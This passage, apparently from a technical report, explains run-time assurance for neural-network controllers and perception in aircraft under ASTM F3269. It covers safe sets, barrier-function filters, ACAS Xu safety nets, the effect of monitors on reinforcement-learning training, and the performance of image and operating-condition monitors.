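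A misrecognized instruction creates a similar problem. Suppose an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to climb to 5,000 feet, but a speech-recognition network enters 9,000 into the autopilot. The aircraft climbs through 5,000 feet towards other traffic while staying well within every limit on its speed, attitude and height above the ground. A monitor could enforce the 5,000-foot limit if the instruction also arrived as a digital message, but if it came only by voice, the monitor would need its own speech recognition.

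## Monitoring a learned controller

The second premise of the argument for run-time assurance is that a simple monitor can detect in time that the aircraft is approaching a limit. This premise is easiest to defend when the neural network is a controller, because its output is a command to motors or control surfaces, and the laws of motion determine how that command affects the aircraft. A monitor can therefore predict the effect without information about how the network computed the command.

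Suppose a drone is flying straight towards a geofence at 10 metres a second and can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 12.5 metres, to stop. If it is 10 metres inside the fence, it will cross at about 4.5 metres a second even under full braking. A monitor that checked only the drone's position would not detect the problem until the drone was outside.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two sets of states for this reason. The constraint set contains every state that is within the limits now. The safe set contains only those states from which the aircraft can stay within the limits indefinitely. If d is the drone's distance from the fence and v its speed towards it, the constraint set is d ≥ 0, and the safe set for an approaching drone is

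h(d, v) = d − v²/8 ≥ 0.

The 8 is twice the braking deceleration, so h is the distance left over after an emergency stop. For a drone 20 metres from the fence and flying at 10 metres a second, h is 7.5 metres. Under full braking, the distance to the fence and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and a drone that starts in the safe set remains there. The safe set is therefore control invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some available command keeps the system in it.

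### A safe region computed in advance

Engineers can compute the safe set before the flight and store it in the monitor. They usually use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system can reach from a given starting point. To find the safe set, they work backwards from the fence and rule out every state from which the drone could not avoid crossing it. For this drone, the result is the formula above. For a more complicated aircraft, a computer has to approximate the set, usually on a grid of states.

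In flight, the monitor calculates the state that the network's command would produce one time step later and checks whether that state is in the region. Suppose it does this ten times a second, the drone is 15 metres from the fence, and the network commands full acceleration towards it. A tenth of a second later, the drone would be 13.98 metres from the fence, moving at 10.4 metres a second, and would need 13.52 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the command. If the network repeats the command, the drone would next be 12.92 metres away and need 14.58 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects it and the recovery function stops the drone about half a metre short of the fence.

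Reachability analysis can also run forwards from the drone's present state. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting every position a drone might reach over the next 5 to 20 seconds, allowing for wind. This calculation is too slow to perform in flight, so the monitor looks up the possible displacement for each range of speeds and accelerations in precomputed tables and adds it to the drone's current position. The same tables work anywhere because the displacement does not depend on where the drone starts.

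Such tables make the monitor conservative, because each entry has to cover the worst state in its range. An entry for speeds from 9 to 10 metres a second, for example, has to allow 12.5 metres for stopping, although a drone at 9 metres a second needs only about 10.1. Baheri and colleagues' paper is a proposal, and it covers only fixed fences, fixed obstacles and other aircraft whose movements the operator controls.

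### Predicting the backup manoeuvre in flight

The monitor can avoid storing a large region by simulating the recovery function during the flight. It first calculates the state x that the network's command would produce, and then predicts what would happen if the recovery function took over from there. It accepts the command if

φ(t; x) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) ∈ B.

Here φ(t; x) is the predicted state t seconds after the recovery function takes over, and A is the constraint set. B is the backup set, a small set of states in which the aircraft can remain safely. B might be hovering inside the fence for a drone, or a circular holding pattern for an airplane, which cannot hover.

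The second condition prevents the monitor from stopping its prediction too soon. Suppose the drone is 12.2 metres from the fence, moving at 10 metres a second, and the monitor looks only two seconds ahead. After two seconds of full braking, the drone would be 0.2 metres inside the fence, so the first condition would hold. But it would still be moving at 2 metres a second and would need another half metre to stop, which would take it past the fence. The second condition fails because the drone is not yet hovering, so the monitor rejects the command.

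A complete stop from 10 metres a second takes 2.5 seconds. If the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second, the monitor calculates 25 steps for every command, while checking a stored region takes one comparison. The simulation is easy to adapt to changes. If the drone picks up a heavy parcel, engineers only have to update the mass, whereas they may have to recompute a stored region. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system uses this simulation method. However, Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

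Prediction may also relax the third and fourth premises, which require an assured recovery function that works. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which the backup controller need not be reliable and could even be a neural network. It proposes a manoeuvre, and the monitor checks the whole predicted path before relying on it. If the next proposal fails the check, the aircraft follows the last path that passed. The design reduces the evidence needed for the backup controller, but not for the equipment that must hold the aircraft to the stored path in gusty wind. F3269 does not use this design.

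### Changing the command as little as possible

Both methods above leave the network's command alone until the last safe moment and then replace it entirely. A safety filter makes a smaller correction earlier. If u is the drone's acceleration towards the fence and u_net is the acceleration the network has commanded, the filter chooses the u that minimises

(u − u_net)², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 and −4 ≤ u ≤ 4.

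The first condition limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. With α equal to 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres a second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 metre a second. A margin of zero must not shrink at all. If the aircraft always has some command that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function.

The drone's distance from the fence shrinks at the rate v, and its stopping distance grows at the rate vu/4. The condition therefore becomes

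u ≤ 4(αh/v − 1).

The table compares a filter that uses α = 1 with a monitor that switches to full braking, for a drone travelling at 10 metres a second.

| Distance from fence | Margin h | Highest acceleration the filter allows | Response of a switching monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 m | 20 m | 4 m/s² | Passes on the network's command |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 | Passes on the network's command |
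| 17.5 m | 5 m | −2 m/s² (gentle braking) | Passes on the network's command |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² (full braking) | Switches to full braking |

If the network commands a constant speed, the filter starts to slow the drone at 22.5 metres. With α = 2, it would start at 17.5 metres and brake more sharply. By choosing α, the designer decides how early and how sharply the filter brakes.

The function h has to include speed. If h were the distance d alone, its rate of change would be −v regardless of the network's command at that instant, so the condition would not limit the command.

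A filter is most useful when only part of a command is dangerous. Suppose the drone is 17.5 metres south of the fence and the network commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared north and 2 east. The filter changes the northward part to −2 and leaves the eastward part alone, so the drone can turn and fly along the fence. A switching monitor would let the drone speed up until it was about 14.6 metres from the fence and then stop it.

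Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering in a simulation with the same equations of motion as this drone. The primary controller always commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. Both methods kept the vehicle clear of the obstacle and allowed it much the same range of positions and speeds, although the filters were slightly more restrictive.

### Whether a filter fits F3269

F3269 requires a switch that passes on the output of exactly one source, whereas a filter can output a command that neither the network nor a conventional controller produced. Hobbs and colleagues write that the standard's second edition "opens the door" to filters, but the requirements described earlier are still written for a switch.

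A designer could satisfy them by treating the filter as the recovery function. The monitor would pass on the network's command when it met the barrier condition and select the filter's output when it did not. The filter would need the network's command as an input, and F3269 lets a recovery function use only assured data from the input manager, so the command would have to pass through the input manager's checks first. The filter's output would still partly depend on an unassured command, but the designer could argue that the barrier condition makes that output safe. This is an interpretation of the standard, and an applicant would have to persuade the certification authority to accept it.

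The designer would also have to assure the filter, which may be harder than assuring a fixed manoeuvre. For one drone and one fence, the filter only has to pick the lower of two numbers. With several fences, obstacles and directions of movement, it has to solve an optimisation problem many times a second, on time each time. Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for example when a gust has already pushed the drone out of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for these cases, so a design with a filter will probably still need a switch.

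Switching to a verified controller remains a standard recommendation for learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it even for vehicles that use large language models to interpret their surroundings.

### Training a network with a monitor in place

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more reward. A monitor can prevent dangerous actions during this training, but the agent may then learn to rely on the monitor and never learn to avoid those actions itself.

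Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested how a monitor affects a learned controller during and after training. Their work predates the current generation of learned systems and used small networks, but its design is unusually careful. Because the outcome of reinforcement learning varies with the random numbers used in training, they trained ten agents for each combination of task, learning algorithm and monitoring arrangement, or 880 in total. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking one spacecraft with another, in two dimensions and in three. The docking monitor enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft approached. After training, they tested each agent 100 times, both with and without the monitor.

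The table shows the success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with a monitor that predicted the backup manoeuvre. In some arrangements, the agent lost a little reward each time the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
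| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the monitor, and that a penalty makes this less likely. The penalty did not prevent dependence in two-dimensional docking. Agents trained the same way also differed, so a developer has to test the particular agent that will fly.

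An agent can depend on its monitor even if its success rate barely changes without it. In two-dimensional tests of another type of monitor, which used a stored safe region, agents trained without a penalty docked 85 per cent of the time with the monitor and 83 per cent without it. But without the monitor they broke the safety limits on an average of 155 out of 230 time steps. Agents trained with the penalty docked slightly more often and broke the limits on only about one step per test. The agents trained without the penalty had learned to dock but not to obey the speed limit, because nothing in their reward reflected it.

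Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the monitor's corrected command as if the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way never docked in two dimensions when the monitor used a stored region. On the pendulum, they lasted an average of 65 out of 200 steps once the monitor was removed. The most consistently successful training method used no monitor, only a penalty for breaking the limits. A developer who trains entirely in simulation, where crashes do no damage, may therefore have little reason to include the monitor during training.

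The argument for run-time assurance still holds when an agent depends on the monitor, because the monitor will also be present in flight. But an agent that constantly needs the monitor to intervene is the kind of complex function ASTM warns against.

Recent work mostly treats the monitor as part of the system that the agent learns to control. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents that choose both a command and how long to wait before issuing the next one. On a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, agents trained with the monitor and a penalty could wait between 1.27 and 1.84 times as long as agents trained with neither. The experiment removed the monitor and the penalty together, so their effects cannot be separated. In another test on the pendulum, with the waiting time fixed, the monitor overrode the agent on 80.6 per cent of steps. The pendulum stayed up, so an operator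 could easily miss how little the agent was contributing.

*FAITH* (2026) learns the filter as well. In one test, the safety rate without a filter was 21.53 per cent. Agents earned more reward when they trained with the filter, because they adapted to its corrections. In another test, a fixed copy of the learned filter kept a newly trained agent safe every time. Under F3269, however, a learned filter would itself be an unassured component, so its designer would need to verify it or put an assured monitor behind it.

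### ACAS Xu: a network with a safety net

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. When another aircraft comes close, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposal to replace the tables with 45 small neural networks that approximate them in about 3 megabytes. But the networks may give wrong advice in some situations, which could turn the aircraft towards the other one.

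Damour and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises and extends. Damour's team divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles. For each box, they used a verification program to try to prove that the network could give only advice consistent with the original table. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's entries for that box in what they called a safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net for the current situation first, and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

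In the two best designs, the networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. The networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes, far less than the original table, and the safety nets needed only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The study covered only part of the system, with both aircraft flying at fixed speeds and only one value for the time remaining until the closest approach.

Christensen and colleagues applied the idea to two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every stored point, about 2 million for turns and 36 million for climbs and descents. In the best designs, the networks matched the tables at 97 per cent or more of the points, and the safety net supplied the correct advice at the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turns and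 more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. The comparison proves agreement only at the stored points, and a real encounter usually falls between them. The boxes of the 2021 study give a stronger guarantee there, because each proof covers every situation inside the box.

In F3269's terms, the check acts as monitor and switch, and the stored entries are the recovery function. But the arrangement requires a complete table of correct answers, which most learned controllers lack. It also gives up one of the main benefits of run-time assurance, a monitor that is valid for any network, like the drone's braking formula. This safety net lists the mistakes of one network, so developers have to compile it again whenever they retrain.

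Agreement with the table also does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other. Engineers have to follow both aircraft through the whole encounter to show that, because each piece of advice changes the situation for the next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this with reachability analysis and verified the networks for both simplified systems. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found that networks based on an early version of the real system were unsafe.

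### Learned agents in flight

In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA flew learned agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A were ready to take over. These flights showed that learned agents can control a fighter, but an uneventful flight provides little evidence about a monitor, because a monitor intervenes only when the agent approaches a limit.

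The F-16 flights in which a human pilot deliberately pushed against a geofence and an altitude floor tested the limits more directly, but a pilot may not try the commands that a network would issue. A network can alternate between full acceleration and full braking every tenth of a second, which no pilot would do and which may expose delays in the controls. A more demanding flight test would use a network trained specifically to cross the limit, with the monitor's designers unaware of its methods.

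### Errors in the model

The main objection to all three methods is that their guarantees hold only for a model of the aircraft. The drone in the example brakes at 4 metres per second squared the instant it receives the command. A real drone first has to tilt backwards, and the wind may be pushing it towards the fence. The table shows the drone's stopping distance from 10 metres per second under different assumptions.

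| What the model includes | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Immediate braking at 4 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| A tailwind that reduces braking to 3 m/s² | 16.7 m |
| 0.3 seconds to tilt, while the drone still accelerates at 4 m/s² | 18.9 m |
| Both the tailwind and the delay | 25.3 m |

A monitor that used the simplest model would intervene at half the necessary distance from the fence, so the drone would cross it even though the monitor's proof was correct.

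Hobbs and colleagues respond by including the uncertainty in the model. The designer specifies the largest disturbance the drone has to withstand and requires the barrier condition, or the predicted manoeuvre, to hold for every disturbance up to that size. The monitor in the example would then use 25.3 metres. This answers the objection for disturbances within the limit, but a stronger gust or a failed motor would still invalidate the guarantee. Flight tests can support the chosen limit because they concern the airframe and the weather, which engineers know how to measure. The tests do not have to be repeated for each new network if they covered the harshest commands a network could give.

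The methods also assume that the monitor has accurate values for the drone's position and speed. Designers can add a margin for ordinary sensor errors, as they do for a height threshold, but the errors can be much larger when a second network estimates the position from camera images.

### Many variables and cautious margins

A safe region is easy to compute when it depends only on a distance and a speed, because a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points. A drone moving in three dimensions has three coordinates of position and three of velocity, so its grid would have a trillion points. Its attitude and rotation add six more variables, which makes the grid too large for any computer to fill. Faster methods fit a simple shape inside the true safe region, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, that shape may be much smaller than it needs to be.

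Predicting the backup manoeuvre largely avoids this problem, because the monitor follows a single path from the current state instead of mapping every possible path. Allowing for wind turns that path into a set of possible paths, but there are fast ways to compute a box that contains them. Baheri and colleagues' tables avoid the problem by treating each direction of movement separately. This is acceptable when movement in one direction does not affect movement in another, which is a reasonable approximation for a slow drone but a poor one for an airplane that has to bank to turn.

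Both simplifications make the monitor more cautious, which limits what the network can do. On a field 100 metres wide, a drone that must turn back 25 metres from either edge can use only the middle half at full speed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a similar effect on a simulated cart-pole. Without a term that discouraged unnecessary corrections, the learned filter still kept the system safe, but it was more restrictive and the controller performed worse.

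A network can recover some of this loss by learning how much margin it needs. Under the same assumptions about wind and delay, a drone that slows to 5 metres a second needs only about 9 metres to stop, so it can work much closer to the edge. Training the network with the monitor active and a penalty for triggering it encourages the network to slow down there. The developer then has to test the network without the monitor as well, and count violations as well as completed missions, to find out whether it has learned to slow down or relies on the monitor to brake.

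## Monitoring learned perception

A monitor for a learned controller needs accurate measurements of the aircraft's position and speed. In learned perception, a neural network supplies such measurements, usually from camera images. Suppose the network estimates that a taxiing airplane is 1 metre from the runway centreline when the true distance is 12 metres. The steering controller will respond correctly to the wrong distance. The monitor can't detect the error by checking the estimate against the laws of motion, because a distance of 1 metre is physically possible.

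Perception is therefore the hardest case for the premise that a simple monitor can detect the approach to a limit in time.

### The missing reference

The objection has four steps:

1. To detect that the network's answer is wrong, a monitor needs another way of finding the right answer.
2. F3269 requires the monitor's inputs to be assured, so this other source has to be assured too.
3. If the source is accurate enough and available wherever the network operates, the aircraft could steer by it, and the network is unnecessary.
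4. If the source is sometimes missing or too inaccurate, the network sometimes operates when no monitor can detect its errors.

Designers therefore either do not need the network or cannot always monitor it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor can check a learned component against redundant measurements, but that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. The problem also occurs outside aviation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so operators watch for changes in the data instead.

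One reply is that step 3 wrongly assumes that monitoring needs the same accuracy as steering. Suppose the airplane must stay within 15 metres of the centreline, and an assured satellite position may be wrong by up to 5 metres. Steering by satellite alone could put the airplane 5 metres to one side of the line. But a monitor can use the same position to take over whenever the measured distance exceeds 10 metres. Because the error is at most 5 metres, the monitor will detect every deviation beyond 15 metres and will raise no false alarms while the network keeps the airplane within 5 metres of the line.

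In general, if the aircraft must stay within m of the line and the source's largest error is s, the monitor has to act at a measured distance of m − s, and the network can avoid false alarms only by keeping the aircraft within m − 2s of the line. A real monitor also needs a margin for stopping. On a taxiway with 4 metres to spare, a source with a 5-metre error is useless, because m − s is negative. A cruder source is enough only where the aircraft has plenty of room.

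Alternatively, the monitor can check the operating conditions instead of the network's answers. For example, developers can measure how often the network is wrong on marked runways in clear daylight. The monitor then only has to check that current conditions resemble those of the tests, which it can do without knowing where the runway is.

Accepting this second reply means giving up part of the original argument. If the network is wrong on one image in a hundred under the tested conditions, a monitor that keeps it within those conditions does not lower that error rate. Someone still has to show that the rate is acceptable, so the safety case again depends on design-time evidence about the network.

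### What perception monitors check

Neural networks can also guide landings from camera images, and the FAA has studied this use for small private aircraft. The table compares the main types of perception monitor, using landing as the example.

| What the monitor checks | An error it can detect | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Use of the network in fog, when its developers designed it for clear weather | On a clear day, the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway |
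| Out-of-distribution inputs | A smeared lens blurs every image | A van on the runway leaves the image's overall appearance unchanged |
| The network's internal state or confidence | The network gives similar scores to two strips of tarmac | The taxiway produces the same internal values as a runway, and a high score |
| Consistency over time | The reported runway jumps 50 metres between two images | The network reports the taxiway steadily throughout the approach |
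| Consistency with other sensors | The reported runway is far from its position on an assured map | The error is smaller than the other sensor's own error |

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a learned component is designed to work. The idea comes from self-driving cars. An ODD monitor compares measurements such as height, speed and time of day with fixed limits, so engineers can verify it as they would any ordinary program. Its weakness is that it may not use the image at all.

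An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input image with the training images. Some versions calculate simple properties such as average brightness. Others use a second neural network to compress and reconstruct the image, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image differs from the training images. Because this second network is also learned, it has the same assurance problem as the network it monitors.

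Internal-state monitors record the values that the network's computing units produce for correct outputs, and flag an output when its values differ from that pattern. A simpler version rejects low-confidence outputs, but neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong outputs. Each monitor is also built for one particular network, so developers have to rebuild it after retraining, as they do with the safety nets for collision-avoidance networks.

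Dario and colleagues point out that researchers often describe internal-state monitors as out-of-distribution monitors. They want to distinguish the two because an unusual internal value may come from an unfamiliar image or from the network's error on a familiar one, and the monitor can't separate these causes.

Consistency checks need some knowledge of the task. For example, a runway does not move, so its position in the image should change smoothly as the aircraft approaches. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) gives such rules for a network that steers a taxiing drone in a flight simulator. The estimated distance from the centreline must not jump about, and it must not stay exactly the same for long, since a frozen output suggests a fault. Under another rule, an aircraft near the right edge of the runway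 must not keep heading further right for more than, say, ten seconds.

These rules take the distance and heading from the network under test. If the network's estimate is 2 metres when the aircraft is 12 metres to the right, the edge rule does not trigger. He and Schumann include a navigation source such as GPS to improve the monitor, but they do not treat its measurements as verified.

### Cruder sources for a taxiing airplane

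Collins Aerospace built a fuller version of the first reply, for an airplane that taxis by camera. The Assured Autonomy project website lists Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute as its partners in this work for DARPA. A network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images and so guides the steering. Three monitors estimate the airplane's distance from the centreline without using the network:

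- **GPS.** This monitor adds up the velocities from a satellite receiver to track the airplane's position. It is the preferred source. Small errors accumulate, so a sideways velocity error of 0.05 metres a second would put the estimate 3 metres out after a minute. The system can correct it with the vision monitor's estimate.
- **Vision.** A conventional program finds the painted line by looking for edges and patterns. The system uses it when GPS is missing or has the larger estimated error.
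- **Inertial.** This monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two and adds up measured accelerations. It needs no outside signal, but its error grows with the square of time. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared gives half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute, so the system uses this monitor only when the other two are unavailable.

A monitor selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager uses that estimate and the airplane's braking performance to predict where the airplane would stop, then commands normal speed, slow or halt.

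The slow command is useful because a slower airplane drifts less before it stops. Suppose the airplane is 6 metres from the centreline, moving at 10 metres a second and heading 5 degrees away from it, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop and would drift another 2.2 metres sideways. If the position estimate could be wrong by 1.5 metres, the worst stopping point is 9.7 metres from the line, only 0.3 metres inside a 10-metre limit. At 5 metres a second, the sideways drift falls to about half a metre and the worst stopping point to 8 metres from the line. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the airplane stops on the runway less often.

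A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Collins uses it only to decide when the airplane can recover from a temporary slow or halt command. This is a sensible use for a weak monitor because the three position monitors still check the airplane's path if the image monitor wrongly lets the network resume.

To test the system, Collins deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then used to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and used to taxi at noon. In the runs Collins presents, the contingency manager intervened to keep the airplane safe. These are individual demonstrations, and Collins does not give rates of missed errors or false alarms for them.

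Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a mathematical proof that each program meets its specification. These proofs can't show that the confidence estimates are right. If satellite signals reflect off a hangar and the GPS monitor is 8 metres out while reporting an error of 1 metre, the selector will choose the wrong estimate while still meeting its specification. Low sun or worn paint could impair both the vision monitor and the network. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) notes that the published work on this system gives few details of how it checks that the video is valid.

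Collins itself questions more broadly whether designers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, because the monitors only have to measure one distance and airports provide a painted line to measure it from. A monitor for a network that recognises people on the ground has no similarly simple measurement or marking to rely on.

### Checking conditions during a landing approach

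Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested the second reply on this task. They imagined an air taxi that uses a camera to check for people before it lands on a vertiport, a small landing site for such aircraft. A false detection only makes the aircraft wait or land elsewhere, but if the network misses someone, the aircraft may land on them.

The network was a small, fast object detector that drew a box around each person it found and processed up to 15 images a second. The researchers trained it on a public collection of aerial photographs and on images from their own earlier flights. They defined its ODD as a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres a second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position inside geofences around the airfield. They based these limits partly on the available training data and partly on engineering judgement.

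The ODD monitor checks each limit using the aircraft's navigation data. A satellite position gives height above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor subtracts the terrain height, taken from a stored map, to get height above the ground. A switch marks the network's output as trustworthy only if the checks by the ODD monitor and a separate image monitor both pass.

In October 2022, the researchers flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield near Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. They recorded 6,993 images over 12 flights. Some flights stayed within the ODD, and others deliberately left it by flying at 80 metres, at 15 metres a second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The team hand-labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects to detect, and calculated the network's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and recall (the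 share of the objects that it found).

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The network clearly worked better within the ODD limits. The size of the improvement depends on how far the other flights went outside those limits, so an operator whose drones rarely flew so high or fast would gain less. Even within the ODD, the network missed 13 per cent of the objects, and the monitor could not detect these misses. An aircraft can scan several times before landing, but the network may miss someone in dark clothes on dark tarmac every time.

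The height limit also excludes the last 20 metres of the descent. If someone walks onto the vertiport when the aircraft is 15 metres up, the network may detect them, but the monitor will mark the network's output as untrustworthy.

The image monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy and edges. Entropy substitutes for contrast, which has no standard measure. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, then

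H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

so a uniformly grey image has an entropy of zero. The edge measure is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change in brightness. For each property, the researchers fitted a curve to the values in the training images and chose cut-offs beyond which there were too few examples to trust the network.

On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape over the lens blurred the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly distinguished these images from the others, but the edge measure separated them completely, staying at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it. The test covered only one severe kind of blur over one airfield. A light smudge might give a value between these two, and smooth, empty ground might produce few edges even through a clean lens.

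The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, and it ran on the same computer as the network. The flights therefore tested whether the monitor could filter the network's output, but not an automatic change of control or the independence that F3269 requires.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution monitor detects unusual images, but the aircraft needs a warning when the network's answer is wrong. A network may easily find a runway in an unusual orange sunset because the runway's shape is still clear, and it may fail on an image that looks ordinary. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a particular network is right its "model scope". This set overlaps with the set of familiar images but isn't identical to it, and nobody can determine its exact boundary, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image.

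He and Schumann found that only some unusual images made their network fail. The network had learned from images taken at 9:00. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the tracking effectively stopped working, so they added a rule that allows the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. They also simulated dirt on the lens. In most places a patch of dirt made little difference, but in a few it prevented the aircraft from following the line.

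Dario and colleagues measured how well the two properties match. They trained a small object detector to find runways in synthetic images made with Google Earth, using 6,410 images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew a box that didn't match the true one closely enough. By this strict test, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

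The researchers then added three monitors. The ODD monitor checked that the aircraft was inside an approach cone, defined by a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and limits on the aircraft's angles. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check this because the images came with no weather data. The out-of-distribution monitor used the German team's four image properties. The internal-state monitor collected values from the network's last layer for correct detections, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. It rejected detections whose values fell outside all the boxes.

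The study reports wrong and right answers rejected as shares of all the images. The last column of the table follows from those figures.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal state | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
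| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since the three together caught nearly half of the errors. However, the monitors also rejected 39 per cent of the right answers, and an aircraft that trusted only the accepted images would still get a wrong answer more than one time in six. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 20 per cent of the wrong answers and 19 per cent of the right ones, which is little better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors rejected too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

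The ODD monitor is meant to keep the network within the conditions its developers planned for. An operator might want to reject an image from outside those conditions even if the network's answer was right, so such rejections don't necessarily count against the monitor.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. With medium defocus blur, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, so no wrong answer got past it. In light fog, it rejected 37 per cent of the wrong answers and 41 per cent of the right ones, so an accepted answer was slightly more likely to be wrong than an average one.

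The internal-state monitor had the opposite weakness. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of the images, and the monitor caught only about one in seventeen of these errors. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway.

### Letting the monitor use a learned output

F3269 usually rules out letting a monitor use the output of a learned component, but *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor may do so under stated conditions. Its example is a self-driving car, but the reasoning could also apply to a taxiing airplane.

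The design extends an earlier one, Perception Simplex, which answers the missing-reference objection by asking an easier question. The car's learned system identifies objects and plans a route around them. A conventional program uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to establish only whether something solid is ahead. Its designers derived a condition under which it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

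y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.1 metres for b, the program would be certain to detect an obstacle 60 centimetres high at 50 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour. Below that speed, the monitor can always stop the car before it hits an obstacle of that height, whatever the learned system has missed.

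The program has no information about where the lanes are, so it also stops the car for obstacles beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex lets it use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The program then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

To decide whether such borrowing is safe, Bansal and colleagues proceed in steps:

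1. Draw every function in the system, with an arrow from each function to any other that depends on its output. Faults can spread along the arrows. The drawing must contain no loops, and all paths must end at a single final function, such as the one that issues the driving command.
2. Find the function that the monitor protects against, here the learned obstacle detector.
3. Find the function whose output the monitor would borrow. If the obstacle detector depends on it, borrowing is forbidden. For example, a faulty program that cleans up the sensor data could erase an obstacle before either the detector or the monitor received the data.
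4. If the borrowed function depends on the obstacle detector, borrowing is excluded as well, because the new arrow would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.
5. If no path of arrows connects the two functions in either direction, borrowing is allowed.

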